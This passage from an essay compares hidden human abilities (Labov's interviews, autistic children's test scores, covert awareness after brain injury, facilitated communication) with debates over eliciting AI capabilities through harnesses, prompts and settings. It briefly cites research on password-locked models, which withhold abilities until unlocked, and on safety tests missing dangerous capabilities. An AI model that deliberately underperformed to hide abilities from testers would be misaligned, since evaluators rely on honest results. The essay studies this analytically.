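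Labov's *Academic Ignorance and Black Intelligence* reproduces one of these interviews. A friendly white adult puts a toy on the table and tells a boy to say everything he can about it. The boy gives answers such as "a spaceship" and "like a plane", after silences of up to 20 seconds. Labov argues that the boy was defending himself, because he had learned that anything he said to an adult in that position could be held against him.

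A friendlier or more familiar interviewer was not enough to solve the problem. Labov's colleague Clarence Robins, a black man who had grown up in Harlem, knew the neighbourhood's boys and was good at getting older ones to talk. But when he interviewed eight-year-old Leon, he got little except "Nope". Leon said that he had never been in a fight, been hit or hit anyone.

The team then sent Robins back with potato chips and Leon's best friend, Gregory. Robins, who was six feet two, sat on the floor. He also brought up rude words and forbidden subjects, to show the boys that nothing bad would happen if they did the same in front of a microphone. This time Leon joked, traded insults and discussed with Gregory whether God could make magic. The two boys had so much to say that they kept interrupting each other.

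Robins conducted both interviews, so Leon's new fluency can't have come from replacing a stranger with someone he trusted. But Robins changed four things at once, so nobody can tell which mattered. The topic changed too, and a boy may have good reasons not to tell an adult about his fights. Labov gives no score for either conversation, and it's impossible to tell from one child how often interviews go wrong in this way.

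However, one child is enough to show that a nearly silent interview can hide fluent speech. Robins could suggest a subject, but the jokes and arguments were the boys' own. Labov went further and wrote that standard intelligence and reading tests would also badly underestimate Leon. He may have been right, but talking well with a friend doesn't show that a boy can read. To find out, someone would have had to give Leon a reading test in the more relaxed setting.

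### Intelligence tests that require speech

A test can hide a person's ability if it also requires an unrelated skill. Several parts of the Wechsler intelligence scales require a person to understand speech and answer aloud. Raven's Progressive Matrices is a set of visual puzzles in which the person picks the piece that completes a pattern, and it needs no spoken instructions. *Autism-Specific Covariation in Perceptual Performances* reports that children with impaired hearing score about average on Raven's, but in the range for intellectual disability on the verbal part of the Wechsler. Their low verbal scores therefore don't show that they can't reason.

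In 2007 Michelle Dawson and her colleagues reported a similar gap in autistic people. Autistic children and adults scored an average of 30 percentile points higher on Raven's than their Wechsler results predicted, according to *Functional Alterations in Neural Substrates of Geometric Reasoning*. Later work found that children with Asperger's syndrome, a diagnosis then given to autistic people who had learned to talk at the usual age, also did better on Raven's than other children with the same Wechsler score. *The Level and Nature of Autistic Intelligence II* criticizes researchers for often dismissing such strengths as isolated "islets of ability" instead of asking whether the other tests were suitable.

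The problem can be much worse for children who speak little. In a school study of about 30 autistic children, *Autistic children at risk of being underestimated*, only six could complete any part of the Wechsler, and only one completed enough to get an overall score for visual reasoning. That child scored 66, in about the lowest 2% of the population, but was at the 63rd percentile on a children's version of Raven's. Five of the six scored above average on Raven's.

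Some children in the study scored low on Raven's. Three who could not do any of the Wechsler but managed a different test called the Leiter scored at the 7th percentile or lower on Raven's. This makes the other children's high scores more believable, because a test that everyone passed would not show which children had the ability.

The need to talk can't be the whole reason for the gap, because the Leiter doesn't require speech either. Four of the six children took it, and all four did much worse on it than on Raven's. One scored at the 14th percentile on the Leiter and the 90th on Raven's. Many autistic people are good at visual tasks, such as finding a shape in a crowded picture or copying a design with blocks, and that strength may raise their Raven's scores. If so, Raven's may overestimate some of their other abilities, while the Wechsler underestimates this one.

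Someone who scores at the 90th percentile on Raven's can solve puzzles that most people of the same age can't, even if their Wechsler score isn't high. An examiner who knows the answers might accidentally give hints, but examiners usually know the Wechsler answers too, so hints wouldn't easily explain why only the Raven's score is high.

### Following commands in a scanner

Doctors usually test whether someone with a severe brain injury is aware by asking the person to move, look at something or speak. A patient who understands everything but can't control any muscle will fail.

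In 2006 Adrian Owen and his colleagues tried a test that required no movement. Five months after an injury, their patient, a 23-year-old woman, was in a vegetative state, meaning she was awake at times but showed no sign of awareness. They put her in a scanner that tracks blood flow in the brain and asked her to imagine playing tennis, and then walking through her home. Each request increased blood flow in particular regions, much as it did in healthy volunteers, according to *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*.

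*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) combined results for 353 adults from six centres. Of these, 241 had not followed any command at the bedside. When researchers asked these patients to do things such as imagine opening and closing a hand, 60 (25%) responded on a brain scan or on an EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp.

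The bedside examiners didn't know the results of the brain tests, and software did most of the interpretation. The instructions weren't secret, but a hopeful nurse or relative couldn't produce the right activity in a patient's brain. Hearing the word "tennis" might still set off some activity without any understanding, but Bodien and colleagues argue that an accidental response is less likely because patients had to keep up the tasks for minutes.

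The 25% figure is rough. It ranged from 2% to 45% between centres, which recruited different patients and used different methods. More worryingly, the scans and EEGs agreed with each other hardly more often than chance. Bodien and colleagues suggest that patients' awareness may come and go, or that the two methods may measure different things. Some of the positive results may also have been false, especially since a response on either test was enough to count. Even so, only a very high rate of false positives could explain all 60.

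The brain tests missed people too. Another 112 patients had followed commands or spoken intelligibly at the bedside, but only 43 (38%) responded on a scan or EEG. Imagining tennis for several minutes may be harder than squeezing a hand once. In the centres' earlier trials, between 70% and 100% of healthy volunteers had responded.

This control group shows that about 62% of patients who can follow commands will fail the brain test anyway. Suppose a doctor thinks an unresponsive patient is equally likely to be able or unable to follow commands, and the test never gives a false positive. After a failed test, the probability that the patient can follow commands is 0.62 ÷ (0.62 + 1), or 38%. The true figure may differ, because patients who can't respond at the bedside may not resemble those who can. Still, these measurements support a family that refuses to give up after one failed test.

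### Why these explanations held up

The mouse case is the only one in which a randomised experiment tied the failure to a particular cause. Robins changed several things about Leon's interview, and intelligence tests differ in many ways besides the need to speak. Owen worked around the obstacle rather than removing it, since his patient still couldn't move. In every case, though, the researchers said what the obstacle was, and a test that avoided it revealed an ability that nobody else present could have supplied. Dogs that searched badly for a stranger and well for their own trainer meet roughly the same standard, because the trainer didn't know where the targets were. Some AI models whose scores rose after developers changed the software around them may meet it too.

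The failures also differed from those in most tests of facilitated communication. The frightened mice stayed away from the smell, Leon said "Nope", and the patients did nothing. None of them gave a clear answer that matched what someone else had seen, unlike the Finnish children who typed their facilitators' words.

### Rom Houben

Rom Houben, a Belgian man with a severe brain injury, had an ability that doctors missed and was credited with another that he didn't have. Doctors believed for 23 years that he was in a vegetative state. Then the neurologist Steven Laureys scanned his brain and found activity that differed little from a healthy person's. In November 2009, Houben became famous around the world when he appeared to describe his experience by typing, with a speech therapist supporting his hand. He supposedly told the German news magazine Der Spiegel that the discovery that he was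 conscious "was my second birth". He was also supposedly writing a novel.

Laureys later tested the typing more rigorously. His team showed Houben an object or spoke a word while the facilitator was out of the room, then brought the facilitator back to help him answer, as KPBS (2010) reported. Houben couldn't identify an apple. He got none of the 15 objects and words right, according to Der Spiegel's *Rettung für die Verschütteten* (2010). Laureys had spread the tests over several weeks so that one bad day would not decide the result. He also found that Houben's right arm was too weak and poorly controlled to work the keyboard, as Respectful Insolence's *Update on the case of coma man Rom Houben* (2010) explains.

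A Belgian sceptics' group, SKEPP, ran its own tests on 4 February 2010, when the institution caring for Houben invited it to advise on an evaluation. In a statement published by Respectful Insolence (2010), the group said that his typed answers to simple questions were intelligible and sometimes elaborate, but "all completely wrong" when the facilitator didn't know the questions. Houben typed with his eyes closed most of the time.

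The failed tests did not show that Houben was unconscious. ABC News' *Words of Man Thought to be 'Vegetable' Were False* reported that his doctors withdrew the messages but still thought the vegetative diagnosis was wrong. A nearly normal scan is weaker evidence than a response to a command, but Der Spiegel described the researchers as fairly certain he was conscious.

People who said in 2009 that the bedside tests had missed something in Houben were probably right, but those who concluded from this that he was writing the messages were wrong. Advocates of facilitated communication often make this inference.

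The false messages also hid how little anyone had managed to communicate with Houben. Skeptical Inquirer reports that the institution's staff had spent two years trying without success to establish a code based on tiny movements of his eyes or other parts of his body. After the typing failed, Der Spiegel wrote, the work with him had to start over.

Laureys tested three people with brain injuries in this way, and one passed. Der Spiegel reported that this patient, whose diagnosis was similar to Houben's, answered correctly 15 times. If nobody in the room could have given the answers away, he was communicating. Laureys sensibly concluded that every case needs its own check. The result also suggests that even someone with a severe brain injury can sometimes type with a facilitator under blind conditions.

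### How much pressure usually costs

A mouse that won't leave the wall is an extreme example of stress. People taking a test under pressure usually keep answering but may do somewhat worse. *Gender gaps in Mathematics and Language* describes one suggested reason, which is that worry takes up working memory, the limited capacity for holding information in mind while using it.

Psychologists have tried many times to measure how much test scores fall because of stereotype threat, the fear of confirming a bad stereotype about one's own group, such as the belief that women are poor at mathematics. In a well-known 2005 experiment, Michael Johns, Toni Schmader and Andy Martens found that women did worse on a mathematics test if they believed it was meant to measure differences between the sexes. The drop was 0.82 standard deviations, enough to move an average person down to about the 21st percentile.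 Pooled results from other experiments suggested a more typical drop of about a quarter of a standard deviation, which would move the same person to the 40th percentile.

Either drop could keep someone out of university, but neither would leave a competent person unable to do the task. In the Finnish study of facilitated communication, the children went from mostly correct answers to almost none when the facilitator didn't know the answer. A mathematics exam and a spelling test aren't directly comparable, and a person who panics may do far worse than average. Still, someone who blames stress for a drop that large needs much more evidence than the general observation that people do worse when nervous.

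Even the modest estimates for stereotype threat now look doubtful, at least for women and mathematics. *Registered Replication Report* describes eight repetitions of the 2005 experiment, with 1,502 participants. The original finding was based on 45 women. Among the 822 women in the new studies, the threat lowered scores by a negligible 0.006 standard deviations, with uncertainty allowing for a drop of at most about 0.15.

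Other large studies found the same. *The influence of gender stereotype threat on mathematics test scores* reports no effect on girls in an experiment with 2,064 Dutch pupils aged 13 and 14, and no larger effect on those who were anxious about mathematics. Inglis and O'Hagan (2022), in *Stereotype threat, gender and mathematics attainment*, used a British school competition to check an earlier proposal that girls would do better if they gave their gender after the test rather than before, and found no evidence for it.

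There is less evidence about race, but one study bears on the claim that a sympathetic tester matters. Alston, Darity and colleagues tested students at a historically black university in the United States, with either a black woman or a white man running the experiment. Reminding the students of the stereotype didn't lower their scores with either experimenter. Students there may be less vulnerable to the stereotype than black students elsewhere.

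Researchers who study stereotype threat have responded to these failures partly by arguing that the studies didn't test the theory fairly. Murphy, in *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, argues that threat lowers scores only when people are worried about the stereotype, the stakes are high and the test is very hard. She adds that many of the failed studies didn't meet these conditions, and that stereotypes about women's mathematical ability have weakened since the 1990s. She also distinguishes the experience of threat, which she says is nearly universal, from its effect on performance. Even if she is right, the experience could explain a failed test only if it lowered performance.

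Her conditions are specific enough to check, and there is already evidence against one of them. *Largest meta-analysis to date suggests the effects of stereotype threat* (Dolan, 2019) reports a 2019 meta-analysis which found that the effects shrink substantially in circumstances resembling real high-stakes tests. Murphy says a forthcoming meta-analysis finds that the effects on black people's scores have persisted even as those on women's have faded. *On the Limits of Contextual Malleability in Cognitive Performance*, a commentary on the eight repetitions, calls for the theory's supporters to state in advance when threat should lower scores, so that they can't add a new condition after each failure.

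The Psychological Science Accelerator, a network of psychology laboratories, has planned a study that may be the best chance to settle the question for black students. *PSA005* describes a sample of about 2,700 students at 27 American sites. The researchers intend to compare three ways of increasing stereotype threat with three ways of reducing it, and to concentrate on those that seem to affect scores most. If none of them affects scores, it will be hard to blame the result on a poor choice of method for creating the threat.

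## The claim that AI failures reflect poor elicitation

When an AI model scores badly, its developer may blame poor elicitation, meaning that the prompts, tools, settings and training used in the test didn't bring out what the model can do. Much of elicitation happens in the harness, the software around the model that controls what information it receives and keeps, and which tools it can use. Every test of a language model needs some harness, because a model by itself only continues the text it receives. A low score can therefore come from the model, the harness or both. Testers can investigate by running the same model in a different harness.

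### Two settings and a tripled score

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A player has to discover by trial what each button does and how to win. The score compares the number of actions a player takes with a human baseline, so wasted actions lower the score even if the player wins. Anyone can try 25 of the games, but ARC Prize keeps others private and uses them for its official scores.

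People could solve all the ARC-AGI-3 games, but the best models at first scored under 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and attributed the failures to the models' reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, would form the right idea about a game, then drop it and try to explain the game as Tetris, Frogger or Pong instead.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the held-back games in July 2026, which puzzled the company because the model had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each move. At the next turn the model received a record of its past moves with brief notes, but none of the plans or guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game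 afresh. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, which removed the early moves of long games.

OpenAI kept the reasoning from one move to the next and replaced truncation with compaction, which summarises old material when the record gets too long. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

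This is a good comparison because the model and the games stayed the same, and neither setting gave the model any information about the games that it had not already seen or written. OpenAI set its limit at 175,000 tokens (the chunks of text a model reads) instead of characters, but most of the text was game grids, in which one character is about one token.

OpenAI gave no new figure for the held-back games, and the 38.3% can't simply be used in its place. ARC Prize says the public games are harder and expects models to do better on the held-back ones, but Sol did worse on them. If the two settings had raised Sol's official score by the same factor as its score on the public games, it would have reached about 22%. This matters because The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored in official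 testing, although the two figures came from different games and different harnesses.

Sol did not play brilliantly even with its reasoning restored. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester would score 48%.

### ARC Prize runs both versions

ARC Prize settled much of the argument in September, when it tested OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on the held-back games with two setups. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. The "provider adapter" uses the features a model's maker designed for managing long tasks, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize on the November test of Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

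| Model | Games | Standard harness | With retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Held back | 7.8% | No figure |
| GPT-6 Astra | Held back | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Held back | 70.3% | 100% |

So the organisation with the least reason to flatter OpenAI found a large effect of the same kind on games the public had never seen. Higher spending doesn't explain the better score, since ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of the 62.7% run at about $26,000 and the 99.9% run at about $19,000.

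ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning Astra did before each move. With the standard harness, its score rose from 17.5% at the "low" setting to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, including the one with reasoning turned off. Some of the standard scores look erratic. Astra got 35.2% with no reasoning, twice its score at the "low" setting, and because ARC Prize runs each test only once, nobody can say how much of that difference is luck. But luck would not produce a gap of more than 35 points between the adapter and the standard harness at all six settings.

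A reader of this dispute could easily give the harness too much credit. With the same standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, a difference of 55 points. Switching harness added another 37 points. So the newer model was far better at these games under the conditions OpenAI had complained about, and ARC Prize had been at least partly right to blame the older models.

Many people wrongly compared two scores that came from different harnesses. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave a score of 99.9%, and the figure spread alongside Sol's 7.8%. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made this comparison. ARC Prize's *Results* still lists 99.95% and 7.78% in the same column, with no label to distinguish them.

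### Why ARC Prize keeps a common harness

ARC Prize now reports both results, but it has kept the standard harness, partly because it can't cleanly compare models from different companies if each company brings its own software. It also thinks a truly general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions, deciding for itself what to write down. According to The Decoder, the foundation wants to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the engineers who built a system for the task.

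Evidence supports that last worry. In testing with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The people who wrote the harness had evidently supplied much of what the model needed for the first game. If ARC Prize had accepted such harnesses, its scores would have measured how well engineers could study the games.

In his reply to OpenAI, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that are open to every customer and weren't developed for the test. Retained reasoning and compaction meet these conditions. Chollet acknowledged that letting companies use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", which he would tolerate if they reported the settings and the cost.

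ARC Prize's policy is also that people and machines should take the test in the same way, so that nobody gets extra information. OpenAI had the better case here, because human players had no scratch pad or code interpreter but could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. A harness that deletes a model's reasoning may be a poor way to compare models with people, even if it treats all models alike.

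Some systems go well beyond two general settings. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an open model that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of an ARC-AGI-3 competition, running on a single graphics card for nine hours without internet access. The system tested guesses about each game with short runs of moves and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. Frieder didn't train the model on the test games. But one of the selected entries used extra training, and he attributes the result to many choices working together, so it is hard to say how much of the score reflects ability the original model already had.

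### The Illusion of Thinking

A dispute over older puzzles had raised similar problems a year earlier. *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 by a team at Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues), tested so-called reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. It used four puzzles that could be made steadily harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, for instance, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their success rate fell to zero.

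Critics answered that the test was at fault. The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, listed the AI model Claude Opus as an author alongside Alex Lawsen. Lawsen later said he had written it as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but two of its objections still deserve an answer.

One objection was that the models had too few tokens to write out their answers. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the test required the models to list every move. If each move takes about ten tokens, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, but the limit was 64,000. No model could have written out the answer for 13 disks or more, however well it understood the puzzle, so failures at those sizes don't measure reasoning ability.

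The limit doesn't explain the collapse, though, because the models already almost always failed at ten disks, where the solution has 1,023 moves and needs only about 10,000 tokens. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Apple's team also put a correct solution method in the prompt, but it hardly helped.

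One wrong move made the whole answer count as wrong. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete 1,023 moves without a mistake only about 36% of the time. This makes the collapse seem less mysterious, and suggests that a model might understand the method and still fail to carry it out. But someone who needs a thousand correct moves will regard that as a real failure.

The other complaint, that some of the puzzles were impossible, was plainly right. In the river-crossing puzzle, several pairs of people have to cross in a small boat, under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, there is no solution, yet Apple's team included such puzzles and marked the models wrong for not solving them. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, though it could solve a five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes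 31. Neither the output limit nor an impossible puzzle explains that failure. Apple's team suspected that the model had seen few river crossings of that size in training.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both puzzles. They let models solve the tower a few moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the models still had trouble at around eight disks. When they used only river crossings that have a solution, models solved some with more than 100 pairs. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a crossing of that size needs a boat that holds at least four people, so two pairs can row over and one pair can row back, repeatedly, until everyone is across.

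The critics also showed that models could write a short computer program to solve a 15-disk tower. This avoids the output limit, but the program appears in many textbooks, so a model could reproduce it without being able to work through the puzzle.

Later models carried out long procedures more reliably. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and all the facts for a simple running calculation, then measured how many steps they could complete in one go. GPT-5 completed more than 1,000. In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that they had solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using only a small, non-reasoning model. Their harness prompted the model for one move at a time, restated the method and took repeated votes on each move.

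A weak model could make the right move a million times in suitable conditions, but the harness broke up the problem, kept track of the disks and caught the errors. Apple's models had to do all of this alone. The result shows that the task was possible with a language model, but not that the models Apple tested could do it.

### Tests that ask for too much

Small models can fail simply because they have trouble with the way a question is asked. Hu and Frank (2024) studied this in *Auxiliary Task Demands Mask the Capabilities of Smaller Language Models*. They borrowed the idea from research on children, who may understand something but fail a test of it because the test also strains their memory or attention.

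Hu and Frank compared two ways of testing a model's grammar. A tester can ask the model which of two sentences is grammatical, or check which one it assigns a higher probability, a number that every language model calculates anyway. The first method tests the model's ability to interpret the question as well as its grammar. In other tasks, Hu and Frank compared making a model produce an answer with letting it choose from a list. The less demanding method generally gave higher scores, and the difference was greatest for models that were small or had little training.

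An easier test can overstate ability. Someone picking from two answers is right half the time by guessing, and a model may prefer a grammatical sentence only because its words often appear together. Hu and Frank's result shows that a demanding test can exaggerate how far a small model is behind a large one, since the format lowers the large model's score less, but it doesn't show that the higher score is always the true one. The models they studied are tiny by present standards. Today's leading models no longer struggle with questions about grammar, but they can still face other task demands, such as having their notes deleted after every move.

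### How common the problem is

Several organisations that test AI for dangerous abilities regard weak elicitation as a standing problem, and *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) summarises their work. Apollo Research has called the difference between what a model can do and what a naive tester finds the "evals gap". METR found in 2024 that elicitation mattered much more than the model version on some multi-step tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 trends report treats any single result as a snapshot that only makes sense alongside results from other models and settings.

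METR's finding evidently doesn't hold everywhere, since switching from Sol to Astra raised scores on ARC-AGI-3 more than changing the harness did. Each model was OpenAI's best at the time, and they came less than two months apart.

To see how far such problems affect published research, Gringras and Salahshoor searched for papers from 2022 to early 2026 and found 18,574 that tested language models in fields including medicine, law, coding, education and science. They compared each paper's best model with the strongest one publicly available at the time of testing, using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year.

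The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't give the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and used a model scored on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points, though in the same direction. Researchers who report dates may tend to use newer models, so the smaller figure may not be more accurate for the other papers.

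The findings about missing settings don't depend on those estimates. Of the papers on reasoning models whose full text was available, 21.2% said whether reasoning was on or off. In abstracts, which are all that many people read, the figure was 2.2%. About half of the abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, on medical cases without tools or web search, and concludes that language models fail at diagnosis. A doctor who reads only the abstract can't tell how limited the test was.

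An AI model read and classified the papers for the audit. Gringras and Salahshoor checked it against other AI models because they couldn't afford enough human coders, and they estimate that their search caught about 60% of the relevant papers. The most important limit, which they state themselves, is that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". They didn't repeat any of the tests, so a model that failed at diagnosis with reasoning off might also have failed with it on, and a newer model might have failed too.

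They also treat two different problems as poor elicitation. One is testing an old model and applying the result to AI in general, when the old model may have done its best. The other is testing a model with missing or badly chosen settings. Of the two, only the second can hide an ability that the tested model actually had.

Multiplying the separate effects of elicitation choices can mislead, because the effect of one choice can depend on another. Gringras and Salahshoor use multiplication to illustrate how small faults could add up to a large one: if each of nine choices preserved 95% of a model's ability, 0.95⁹, or 63%, would remain. They call this a simplification, and several of the real differences they use to illustrate it involved changing the model as well as the setting. Raising Astra's reasoning from low to maximum more than tripled its score with the standard harness but added less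 than a point with the adapter.

### What the user gets

There is a good case for preferring the lower score. TNW argues that the 99.9% came from an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model. A business that connects the model to its own software in the simplest way may get performance closer to the standard result. If a score depends on an expert spending weeks on the harness, most customers will never get that performance.

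This argument is weaker against OpenAI's two settings than against most others. OpenAI says that ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, already use both, and TNW accepts that any developer can turn them on. For people who use those products, the standard harness was the unusual setup. The argument is stronger against the million-move tower, or against a third harness in which ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code. Astra built maze solvers and other tools there, and ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

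A second difficulty is that companies look for better settings when a score disappoints them. OpenAI investigated the harness because Sol had done badly, and a firm whose model had done surprisingly well would have less reason to check. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford, quoted by TNW, use "benchmaxxing" to mean re-running tests under different conditions until the score improves. They were commenting on OpenAI's launch of Astra, after which the company changed five published figures, mostly in its own favour.

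This kind of selection doesn't affect ARC Prize's results much, since Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting with the adapter. It is a bigger problem for OpenAI's comparison with Opus 5, because OpenAI had improved the conditions only for its own model. Nvidia later built a harness in which Opus 5 cleared every level. A fair contest would give each side the same time and money to find good settings on the public games, then test both once on games neither had seen.

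A high score on one benchmark may not carry over to other work. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra a score of 61 on its general index at launch, the same as the model Astra replaced.

Which score to use depends on the decision being made. A hospital choosing software should test it with the settings its staff will have, because a better result from a harness it can't run is of no use to it. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release has to consider the most capable user. A model that can't plan a cyberattack in a bare harness may manage it in a better one, and attackers won't limit themselves to the default and can take as long as they like to improve on it. ARC Prize had listed Opus 5 at 30.2% since July when another company's engineers showed that the same model could finish the games.

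## How the AI claim compares with the older objections

A company that blames a model's low score on the harness makes the same kind of argument as von Osten, who blamed his horse's failures on the questioner. Both are right that a failed test doesn't prove an ability is absent, which is easy to show with language models. Shigemura (2026), in *Learned but Not Expressed*, collected 300 stories and pieces of practical advice from three leading models and found none in which a miracle or an unexplained coincidence solved the problem. When asked directly for such solutions, each model gave them in at least 80% of attempts. Shigemura was the only judge of the answers. Hardly anyone would doubt that these models can describe a miracle, but someone who had seen only the 300 answers might have.

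Both arguments can also be repeated after any failure, because someone can always suggest another prompt or a quieter room. The people who make these arguments often have a stake in the result. A company wants to sell its model, and a facilitator wants to believe that years of conversations were real. In safety testing, though, a company can benefit from a poor score, because a model that does badly on a test of dangerous abilities is easier to release. The people who complain about poor elicitation may then be outside testers, who have nothing to sell.

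### What a rerun can show

The most important difference is that engineers can copy a model. A person who takes a message-passing test may be more practised, more tired or more upset the next time. Nobody can find out how the dogs that first searched for tiger droppings with a stranger would have done if they had started with their trainer. A model starts every run with the same weights, the numbers it learned in training, and keeps nothing from the last test unless the harness stores it. Testers can therefore change one setting and repeat the test as often as they can afford. They need to run each version of the test several times, because answers vary by chance, and they must check that the company hasn't updated the model in between.

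The suspected cause also tends to be specific. OpenAI blamed the deletion of its model's reasoning, which anyone could undo. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) sets out a routine for this kind of check on models that handle both images and text. It divides a task into steps and measures the model on each step in three ways: without help, with correct results from the earlier steps, and with false ones. If the model fails a step alone but succeeds when given correct earlier results, the problem is probably in an earlier step. If it scores lower with false results than it did alone, the false results are misleading it. Researchers did something similar when they showed facilitators a different picture from the one the speller saw.

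Some of the older objections meet this standard. Dog handlers who blamed taped parcels, for example, named a cause that researchers could remove. Some claims about AI don't meet it, such as "It would work with a better prompt," which is no more informative than a dowser's complaint about interference unless someone produces the prompt or at least says what it would have to contain.

Even a specific complaint can be hard to settle. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute about letter puzzles, in which a model sees how one string of letters changes and has to change another the same way. Models did well with the ordinary alphabet but worse when researchers shuffled it, and critics concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, which those models did badly unless they could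 run a program. Letting them run one would remove that obstacle, but if a person wrote the program and it worked out the pattern as well as counting the letters, the person would have done the reasoning.

### Help that carries the answer

People can give a language model the answer without a physical cue such as a jerk of the head. An engineer who knows the tasks can write prompts or tools that fit them. A tester can give a hint by accident, or run the model repeatedly and keep the attempt that happens to be right. The test questions may also have been in the model's training data. As with facilitators, this can all happen without anyone intending to cheat.

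*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) offers a sensible rule. A model has an ability if it shows that ability in response to some prompt that doesn't effectively supply it. For example, a tester checking whether a model can translate French words into English may tell it to imitate a professional translator, but may not paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt.

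A model can sometimes answer test questions by recalling them from its training data. In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known set of cause-and-effect pairs they were using to study its causal reasoning. Such a model could score well without working out what causes what. Testers can look for this by checking whether the model can complete an item from memory when given part of it, or by writing new items.

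New items can also expose a cue that nobody had noticed. BERT, an older model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues showed in 2019 that shortcuts explained much of its success, such as treating a conclusion as true if it reused enough of the premise's words. BERT did much worse on new examples in which these shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

Held-back tasks work for the same reason as blind trials. Engineers can't build the answer to a puzzle into a harness if they have never seen it. Testing the hand-built ARC-AGI-3 harness on an unfamiliar game showed that it had relied on its engineers' knowledge, just as facilitated communication relies on the facilitator's.

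Control runs can help find the source of an improvement. A tester might run a much weaker model in the same harness. If its score jumps to the same high level, the harness may be supplying the answers, or it may be removing an obstacle that both models faced. Planting a false hint is more revealing. If a prompt subtly suggests B when the answer is C, and the model keeps choosing B, its correct answers in other runs may have come from hints too.

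Retries can make guessing look like ability. On a question with four options, guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. If someone who knows the answer allows ten guesses and keeps a correct one, the success rate rises to 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) uses repeated attempts more carefully, by separating the tasks a model solves at least once from those it solves every time. In its made-up example, a model attempts ten tasks four times each. It solves nine at least once but none all four times, which gives it a ceiling of 90% and a floor of zero. If the tasks are too hard to solve by luck, the model can do most of them, but not reliably. Picking the best attempt is fair when users could do the same, for instance by running code to see whether it works.

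Some kinds of help can't give away the answer. Millière and Rathkopf describe a small experimental model that can repeat its internal calculations before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the ___ "were too big". The model preferred "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more, although the extra repetitions gave it no new information.

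A few worked examples in the prompt can be just as fair, if they show what the task is without revealing the test answers. One study had found that people beat language models at matching subjects and verbs in complicated sentences, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples, they did as well as the people or better, even on sentences more complicated than those the people had seen.

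### What it would mean to lack an ability

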